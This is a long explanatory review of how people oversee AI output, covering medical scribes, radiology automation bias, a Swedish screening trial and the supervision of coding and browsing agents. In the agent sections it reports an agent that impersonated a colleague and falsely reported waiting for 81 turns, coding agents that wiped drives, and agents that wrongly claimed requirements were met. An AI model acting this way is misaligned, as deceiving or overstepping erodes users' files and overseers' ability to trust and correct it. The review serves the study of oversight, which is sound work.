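Asgari and colleagues' rates look much lower mainly because they count errors per sentence. If 1.47% of sentences were invented and errors were independent, about one in four 20-sentence notes would contain at least one invention. The high rate for emergency visits is at least partly due to redaction. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* lists 15 inventions in which the model filled in words that had been blacked out of the original notes, which would not happen with an ordinary record. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) reports that the average potential harm from errors in the GPT-4 summaries was low.

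### What doctors correct before they sign

Most doctors edit their AI scribe's drafts. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), only four of 207 clinicians accepted drafts almost unchanged. At Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words, probably because physicians differ in taste and specialty as well as in carefulness.

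Many of the edits clinicians make to AI-drafted notes correct facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 edited notes from the University of California, Irvine. The edits often concerned tests, symptoms, medicines and diagnoses, and seldom changed only the style. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug) to "Keppra 500 mg". Another changed "due to" to "likely due to", restoring uncertainty missing from the draft.

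These studies show that doctors catch errors, but not what share they catch. Measuring that would require comparing the signed notes with the recordings. The number of missed errors could be large. If 5.3% of all 7,545 drafts at Davis contained a serious error, that would be about 400 drafts. Physicians who caught errors at the same rate as in the message simulation would have signed around 270 of them uncorrected.

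Human review has done much better in at least one setting. It reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of scribe technology. At that rate, only about 50 of the 400 drafts at Davis would have kept their error. But speech recognition tries to write down every word, so its mistakes often look wrong. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch-speaking cardiologists describe similar mistakes by a scribe, which turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. Few doctors would sign a note with mistakes like these, but they could more easily overlook a missing symptom.

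Doctors also seem to find errors readily when asked to look for them. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* (Pakull, Bender and colleagues, 2026), seven cancer specialists marked the errors in 50 AI-drafted letters explaining treatment recommendations to patients. They found at least one critical error in 15 of the letters, but still rated the effort of editing as low. Nobody knows how many errors they missed, but they were reading to find errors, while a doctor clearing an inbox is trying to get messages sent.

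An AI scribe can also make some omissions visible. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which eight psychiatrists in Dubai used one with simulated patients. Its notes marked parts of the standard assessment as "not done", which is how one psychiatrist discovered that nobody had asked about the patient's forensic history. This works for topics on a fixed template, but not for unexpected remarks, which the template doesn't cover.

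### The time that drafts save

Drafted replies save doctors little time. Researchers at New York University found a saving of 7%, or about 20 seconds per reply, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. A doctor who saved 20 seconds on each of 50 messages a day would gain less than 17 minutes, and reading three charts at seven minutes each would take 21. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a live study in which clinicians spent more time reading, spent no less time replying, and wrote longer replies.

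Staff in the New York University study mostly did not use the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the health system's logs for 75 professionals and put overall use at 19.4%. The software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so staff had extra text to look through. The low use suggests that they felt free to reject a draft, unlike the clerks in Poland. But they presumably rejected the drafts that looked unhelpful, and a plausible draft with a hidden error would be among those they kept.

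Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that drafts often lacked clinical context in a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations. Many clinicians still feel that drafts reduce their burden. That could be true even if drafts save no time, since editing a reply may be less tiring than starting one.

The case for scribes is stronger. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites a large study that found modest reductions in documentation time, and the cardiologists who came across the plant-care error estimated a time saving of about 30% per visit in their own clinic. Scribes also let doctors look at the patient instead of the keyboard. In Dubai, an actor playing a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept picking at her dress, and said that psychiatrists noticed it sooner when they were not typing. A doctor who sees more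 during the visit may avoid errors that no review of the note could catch. But correcting drafts also takes time, and physicians testing the two commercial scribes needed almost four and a half minutes per note.

### When the draft becomes the record

Once a doctor signs a scribe's note, it becomes part of the patient's record. One of the serious errors at Davis was a statement that a patient had diabetes when she did not. If a doctor signed such a note without noticing the error, a language model might later include diabetes in a summary of the chart, and even a careful colleague who checked the record would find it there too. This would lower d in the catch-rate formula, and more time or attention would not raise it much, because the record would contain the same error as the summary.

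*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested part of this process by inserting AI-written material into hospital records that predate language models. When other models summarised the altered records, tentative diagnoses without support in the record appeared in the summaries, and standard summary-quality measures did not detect them. The inserted material was artificial, and a clinician who reviewed 24 examples considered only 14 of the inserted diagnoses unsupported. The experiment also covered only one round of summarising, whereas a patient with a chronic illness may collect signed drafts for decades.

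## Radiologists who can see the whole image

A radiologist reading a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, has the underlying record on her screen beside the software's suggestion, whereas a doctor who relies on a chart summary may never see the entry that contradicts it. The radiologist's o in the catch-rate formula is therefore 1. If she accepts a wrong suggestion, lack of access to the evidence isn't the reason, so image reading is a good place to study deference on its own.

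### Twelve wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories running from harmless findings to probable cancer. Each image appeared beside a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

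| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | Almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures for experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. It also reports that the least experienced group gave the system's accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own ratings a median of two. Deferring to the system is sensible for someone who believes that, but it was right on only 28 of the last 40 images.

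If the averages in the table apply to those 40 images, an inexperienced radiologist rated about 25 correctly and a very experienced one 28 or 29. The inexperienced radiologists would have done better by copying every AI suggestion, and the very experienced ones, with a decade of practice, were only about as accurate as the AI they were checking.

### What the experiment leaves open

Dratsch and colleagues did not test how well the radiologists rated the images without suggestions. The drop in inexperienced radiologists' correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If these radiologists would have rated 60% correctly on their own, for example, right suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40.

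A wrong rating also isn't always a sign of deference, since the radiologists misjudged about one image in five even when the AI's suggestion was right. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee doctors, is stricter and counts an answer as automation bias only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion.

In the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) points out that there was no AI system and the researchers invented its suggestions, that no patient depended on the ratings, and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make. As with the faulty draft replies to patients, rarer errors would be easier to miss, while real consequences should make doctors more careful. Radiologists who notice several errors in an hour may also become suspicious and catch more of the remaining ones than they would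 with a system that errs once in a hundred images.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a smaller study that did include readings without AI. Nine readers rated 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 ratings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and was 19 both times for very experienced readers. Long experience seems to have protected readers better here than in the mammogram experiment, though each group probably had only three people.

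Physicians can also defer to advice they believe comes from a person. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels, so replacing a hospital's software with a second doctor would not necessarily solve the problem.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

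The wrong suggestions in these experiments appeared on the screen, where a reader could question them, but when software overlooks a cancer, it displays nothing. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammogram cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

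AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in these cases the readers' eyes settled on the cancers less often and for less time. So at least some readers looked elsewhere, rather than seeing the cancer and deferring to the software, which had not flagged it. A radiologist with the whole image on the screen can still leave part of it unread, much as Cigna's doctors left files unopened. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose cases with many AI errors.

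### Before and after the AI's answer

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recorded people's judgements before and after they saw the AI's. The 94 participants were radiographers, who take X-rays and sometimes interpret them, or radiography students. Each participant looked at three examinations of an arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21, and said whether each image showed an injury or other abnormality. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally the AI's verdict with its confidence as a percentage. They could change their answer after each step.

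The AI had performed well in laboratory tests, but it was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations from a hospital.

| | Correct before AI feedback | Correct after the AI's verdict | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, all participants | 49.2% | 62.6% | +13.4 points |
| AI wrong, all participants | 62.3% | 57.5% | −4.8 points |
| AI wrong, students | 59.0% | 49.4% | −9.6 points |
| AI wrong, qualified radiographers | 68.6% | 64.3% | −4.3 points |

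The participants gained more from the AI's right answers than they lost from its wrong ones. But part of the gain may not have come from the AI, because the first answers were about single images and the last were about the whole examination. A fracture that is invisible from one angle can be clear from another. The researchers did ask for a judgement after showing all the images again, but they left it out of the analysis.

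The loss is less certain than the gain. The percentages are averages across examinations. If every answer counts equally, the gain stays at about 13.5 points but the loss shrinks to about 1.5. (This calculation uses 255 first answers where the AI was wrong, the number needed to match the study's totals, rather than the 225 printed in its table.) Four in ten participants also did the task on a mobile phone, which may explain why participants' first answers were about as accurate as a coin toss.

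RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) mentions several possible safeguards against automation bias, including showing users how confident the system is and teaching them how it reasons. Rainey and colleagues' participants saw the AI's confidence, but on one examination the AI was 99.3% confident in a wrong diagnosis. A confidence figure helps a reviewer only if the system is less confident when it is wrong. The heatmaps, meant to show the AI's reasoning, lowered accuracy on examinations with an abnormality.

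### A trial in which the AI decided who would look twice

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, which two radiologists normally read. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial compared this practice with a system that gives some mammograms only one reader. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one or the other between April 2021 and December 2022.

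In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to BiotechHunter's *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, which reproduces the trial's registry entry. The radiologists saw the scores and marks when they decided whether to call the woman back for further tests.

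Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Sánchez gives the trial's earlier results on cancers found and reading workload.

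| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44.2% lower | |

The 44.2% cut in readings implies that only about 12% of the examinations in the AI group got a second reading. If the standard arrangement requires two readings per examination, 1,000 women need 2,000 readings, and the cut leaves 1,116. First readings account for 1,000 of those, and the other 116 are second readings.

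Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, 82 against 93. The difference could be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse on this measure, and it narrowly did.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it depends mostly on the extra cancers found at screening. The rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 265 in the other, while the interval cancers differed by only 11. Even with 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would have been about 78.5%. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced only at a later screening, and some might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them raised sensitivity without helping her. Sánchez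 notes that the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### Allocating attention instead of proposing a decision

A radiologist still read every mammogram in the Swedish system, and those with high scores from the software got a second reader. The software did not propose a decision for the radiologists to approve, and a mistake in its score did not by itself determine what happened to the woman. At Cigna, by contrast, a mismatch of codes produced a denial that a doctor only had to sign.

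Sorting can also make the second reader's work more productive. In the AI group, about eight women in 1,000 had a cancer that was found at screening or diagnosed between screenings. Suppose six of those eight cancers are among the 120 examinations with a score of 10. The second reader then sees a cancer in one examination out of 20 instead of one in 125, and the prevalence effect should make her less likely to miss it. The other 880 examinations have only one reader. She would see a cancer in one examination out of 440, usually beside a low score that gives her little reason to expect one, so the same effect should make her more likely to miss it.

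The trial does not show how often radiologists deferred to a low score or to the absence of a mark. It also does not separate the effect of the sorting from that of the marks, since the AI group had both. But a cancer missed because a radiologist relied on the software would normally have been diagnosed later as an interval cancer, and there was no sign of a large increase in those. The trial therefore tests the whole arrangement, including any deference, with one program in one country.

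*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes two other trials with different arrangements. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, screening with AI support found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.01 without it. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist plus AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists in that trial did not see the AI's results when they read the images, so they could not defer to the AI at that stage. If the AI's score exceeded a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it.

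The gains in screening are consistent with the eye-tracking study. Suppose radiologists find 71% of cancers without AI, 85% of those that the AI marks, and 39% of those it misses. If the AI marks nine cancers out of ten, they find about 80% overall. If it marks only two out of three, they find just under 70%, slightly less than without AI. A clinic can therefore benefit from software that makes its radiologists worse at finding the cancers the software misses, provided it misses few.

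### Too little weight and too much

Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists in their experiment often gave AI predictions too little weight. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, likewise warns of algorithm aversion as well as automation bias.

Doctors in other fields can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked the model poor questions, but the researchers did not measure which.

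In the results from Rainey and colleagues, participants sometimes rejected correct AI verdicts and sometimes switched to incorrect ones. When the AI was right, 62.6% of final answers were correct. The question had only two possible answers, so the other 37.4% contradicted the correct verdict on the screen. In net terms, about a quarter of wrong first answers became right after a correct verdict, and about one in 13 right answers became wrong after an incorrect one. Participants mostly kept their first opinion, which was reasonable with a system that was right 12 times out of 21, but the same caution would waste much of the value of a good system.

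A single habit can produce both kinds of mistake. Suppose an AI reports a fracture, and its record justifies multiplying the odds of a fracture by nine. A radiologist gives it only half the weight it deserves and multiplies them by three. (On the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for combining evidence, three is halfway between one and nine.)

| Her own estimate of a fracture | After giving the AI half weight | After giving it full weight |
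|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 69% |
| 30% | 56% | 79% |

If the radiologist reports whichever answer is more likely, she rejects the AI's finding in the first case and accepts it in the second. If the first patient has a fracture and the second does not, she will be wrong both times. An observer would accuse her of ignoring the AI in the first case and following it blindly in the second, although she gave it the same weight both times. The right weight also depends on whether the AI tends to fail on the same images she does. If it does, its agreement with her is weaker evidence than its general accuracy suggests.

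So the number of wrong suggestions that radiologists follow does not show whether they trust the software too much in general. For the same reason, a general warning to be more sceptical is risky. Suppose software makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 50 are wrong, and a warning leads a radiologist to replace an extra 2% of the correct ones with wrong answers of her own. That adds 19 errors, so she has to correct 19 more of the wrong suggestions to break even. The calculation changes if some errors matter more than others. A missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary recall, so a screening radiologist has good reason to be more sceptical when the software finds nothing than when it marks something she can look at again.

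## Developers and users who supervise AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running a command, editing a file or clicking through a website, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. A radiologist can look at a whole mammogram before she accepts the software's mark. An agent's supervisor could in principle also inspect everything the agent did, but that may mean reading hundreds of commands and thousands of lines of code she did not write.

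A person supervising an AI agent may see a permission prompt, a trace or the finished product. The agent uses a permission prompt to request approval before it takes an action. A trace lists the steps the agent has taken, usually with short summaries and sometimes with screenshots. The finished product is the program, table or answer that the agent delivers.

The supervisor is usually also the person who wanted the work done. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such a user has to pursue her own goal while overseeing the agent. If she approves a bad action, she may lose her own files, so she has a stronger motive to be careful than Cigna's doctors had. But every prompt she stops to think about delays her own work.

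### What a short command can hide

Suppose an agent asks a developer for permission to run `python3 setup.py`. Developers often run scripts called setup.py to install software, but the prompt doesn't show what this one contains. It might install a package, delete a folder or send her passwords to a stranger. To find out, she would have to open the script and any other files it calls, which could take longer than the job she gave the agent.

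*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses this command as an example of a prompt that cannot support an informed decision. It also shows a prompt from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which asked to replace one word in one file. The user could approve the command and, with the same click, stop Codex from asking again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. That approval would then cover edits to other files.

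The researchers collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, about coding agents that misused their access to files. In 158 of them, the agent had done confirmed harm, such as wiping a drive. The others described a demonstrated attack or a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone. Among reports that made clear whether the user could recover from the harm, 40% involved some permanent loss.

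User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information, with six reports in both groups. In most of these cases, then, nobody looked at the action, and a clearer prompt would have helped only if it had led the user to leave prompts on. Zhong and colleagues think it might, because they blame frequent, uninformative prompts for driving users to approve everything.

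The reports can't show how often prompts work, because a user who rejects a dangerous command has no damage to report. Some reports have more than one cause. Model mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and failures of the software that runs the model and restricts its actions contributed to 218. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, and then reviewed its labels.

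Zhong and colleagues suggest showing users the effects of commands. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, lets the agent run a command but holds back the changes until the user has seen which files it altered. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agent itself noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold for the user to accept or reject. A list of changed files would reveal a deleted folder, but it would help less in spotting a wrong line in a file the agent was supposed to edit.

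### What a 93% approval rate means

Until August 2026, the coding agent Claude Code by default asked users to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how repeatedly clicking to approve leads to approval fatigue. Users approved 93% of the prompts, according to company data cited in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a newer figure of 97%.

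As with the Polish clerks' rare refusals, either figure could result from careful review, and Anthropic thinks most prompts concern safe, routine commands. A rejection also doesn't necessarily mean the user saw a danger, because she may just prefer another way of doing the job.

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may propose fewer commands worth refusing.

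Anthropic also tested how often people stop commands known to be dangerous. According to the website Hyrax, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They stopped roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a program that judges each command automatically, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on. The later commands were therefore probably no harder to recognise, so fatigue is a more likely explanation for the testers' decline. Some of the decline may still have another cause, since testers who click quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

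The test is much better evidence of poor review than the approval rate. But testers may take less care than people who are protecting their own work, and the classifier may have had information that the prompt left out. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it used the comparison to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier, and customers get more out of an agent that doesn't stop to ask. Customers also need to know how often the classifier blocks safe commands, which the 89% doesn't measure, since a program that blocked every command would score 100%.

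Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. That may be right, but a plan contains many decisions and a prompt only one. If a plan had 16 steps and a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each, she would reject about 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without reading them any more carefully than prompts. Users also lose little by rejecting a plan, because the agent hasn't started work.

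### Users who turn the prompts off

Many users stop answering approval prompts. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people use its agents, based on millions of interactions. Blockchain News reports that new users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share exceeds 40% by the time users reach 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

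Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* suggests that experienced users step in when something looks unusual. But users who have switched off approval prompts can stop the agent only by interrupting it, not by rejecting an action, so some of experienced users' extra interruptions may replace rejections. The figures don't show whether these users stop more mistakes overall.

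Automatic approval may have spread for reasons other than growing trust. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reprinted in The Greek Courier, 2026) notes that manual approval was the default setting. Some users may have wanted the agent to be more independent from the start and only changed the setting later.

Users can interrupt an agent only if they see a sign that something is wrong. This works well when the agent spends 20 minutes on the wrong approach, but a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second finishes before anyone can stop it.

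### Traces that look reasonable

A trace can help a reviewer only if it contains signs of the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) covers 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of them, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The errors typically arose in the first fifth of the run and became visible much later. An AI model did the labelling and no human reviewers took part, so the study doesn't show how much of this evidence a person would have found.

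Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. A supervisor who read only those reports would have thought Alex Turner was slow to answer.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies at Microsoft Research on how well people find errors in traces (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). Each involved 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions, screenshots and summaries of groups of actions.

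In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once. It had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe website, and calculate what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes in five of ten, and the aquarium savings in ten of twelve.

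The errors were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed it. Participants called the trace wordy and repetitive, and several doubted the agent's methods but decided not to check. One saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and chose to trust it anyway.

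The second study tested three shorter displays of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text summary with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked text and 15 of 23 with the specification. These counts are calculated from the study's percentages, and "insufficient information" sometimes counted as a correct response. Each display was used with different tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. Participants also took longest with the specification.

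Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. But a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly. An agent can visit the right website, find the right page and copy the wrong price, and a flowchart of those steps would look the same as one for a correct run.

### A better display and the same number of errors

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot, and a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross showed whether the agent had met it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use a web browser.

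| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when they recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report overall accuracy of 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new display. The counts in the first two rows are the ones that fit these percentages and the study's confidence averages. By these counts, the whole gain came from participants accepting two more right answers with the new display. The catch rate was 54% with both displays.

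The green ticks may help explain the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, so it showed a tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Participants who relied on the tick were trusting the agent's report in a more persuasive form. Many also checked the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and missed a mistake elsewhere.

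With only 12 participants, the study can't rule out a moderate effect on accuracy in either direction, and even the gain in speed could be due to chance. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they would not go to such trouble in everyday use, so the catch rate could well be lower when ordinary users work in their real inboxes without a researcher present.

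### Code that passes its tests

Code seems easier to review than a web search, because a developer can run it and see what happens. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people use this advantage. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, change it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before submitting the code, they had to run automatic checks, which the instructions warned covered only basic functions.

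The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had an obvious defect that made the checks fail. In the last two it passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements. For example, one task was to add up the charges for members of a club or gym, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could discover this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

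Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each attempt ended.

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
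| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most participants made an effort, going beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases. But in 34 of the 43 failures they never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect. For example, testing the billing code with ten ordinary charges doesn't show whether refunds work. Asking the agent to "check the code" can also miss a defect if the agent misunderstood the requirement.

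This differs from deference in Skitka's flight simulator, where the gauges openly contradicted the computer. Here participants could see the code, but they had to reason about it or choose the right test to find its defect. Only five failures resembled those in the simulator, with participants passing over contrary evidence in front of them.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that it did at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.1 for the defects they fixed and 3.5 for those they missed. They also spent almost 11 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and about six minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

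Programming skill seemed to matter more than experience with AI agents for fixing the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that practice in delegating work doesn't teach people to check it. The percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

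After participants learned how their solutions to the first three tasks had performed, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. More of them recognised the defect, though they didn't make additional checks more often. One participant said the results made them suspect a trap. Practice could also explain part of the improvement.

An obvious failure may make people more attentive only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

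The 39% catch rate is specific to these defects. Nine of 12 participants caught the defect in the billing task, but only one of 12 noticed that code for a class timetable wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The tasks were short and some participants felt that little was at stake, so they may have taken less care than they would at work. But four of the six tasks began with defective code, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than a developer whose agent is usually right. The prevalence effect suggests that such a developer would miss more defects.

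### How developers review at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervise agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The researchers did not observe the developers at work, but their accounts show how the weaknesses seen in the experiments could arise in an ordinary job.

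Developers do much of their supervising before the agent starts. They write standing instructions, forbid certain actions, agree on a plan with the agent and divide large jobs into small pieces they can test separately. They rarely watch the agent work. Afterwards they review the result, which is harder than reviewing their own code because they don't know why it looks the way it does. When they ask for a correction, the agent may change other parts too, so they feel they have to review everything again.

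This effort at the planning stage supports Hyrax's view that developers take plans seriously. It may also reduce later review work, since a small change with a clear purpose is easier to check than a large one. But several developers then treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent did. Participants in the Microsoft trace studies made a similar mistake when they accepted wrong answers because the steps seemed sensible.

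Developers also treated passing tests as proof that code was correct. One argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code. That is true if the tests cover everything the program must do, but the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study all passed the supplied checks. Agents often write the tests as well. If an agent mistakenly writes a program in which a refund leaves the total unchanged, it can make the same mistake in the test, and the test will pass.

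Another shortcut was to skim the code and the agent's explanation for anything odd. Some developers also trusted the agent most with unfamiliar work. One, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". In the catch-rate formula, this developer's o was 1, since the whole record was open, but d may have been low. Another developer gave two agents the same task and was reassured when they agreed, which is reasonable only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

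Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. The developers also varied their effort with the stakes. One read and approved every line that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration prototype. This is a sensible way to divide limited time as long as the developer can tell which changes are risky, but in the billing task, code that ignored refunds looked finished and passed its checks.

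### What revert rates can show about review

Agents also increase the amount of code that needs review. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a study by Sarkar in which organisations that used the agent in the code editor Cursor merged, or accepted, 26% more of them. Neither figure measures whether reviewers still catch the same share of mistakes.

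A company might use its revert rate, the share of merged changes that developers later undo, to judge whether review is keeping up with output. The rate depends both on how many defects get through review and on how many of those somebody later notices, so it can stay flat as output grows even if review hasn't kept up. In an invented example, a team doubles its output with agents, while its reviewers have no extra time and stop the same number of defective changes as before.

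| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 100 | 200 |
| Changes with a serious defect | 10 | 20 |
| Defective changes that reviewers stop | 6 | 6 |
| Changes merged | 94 | 194 |
| Defective changes merged | 4 | 14 |
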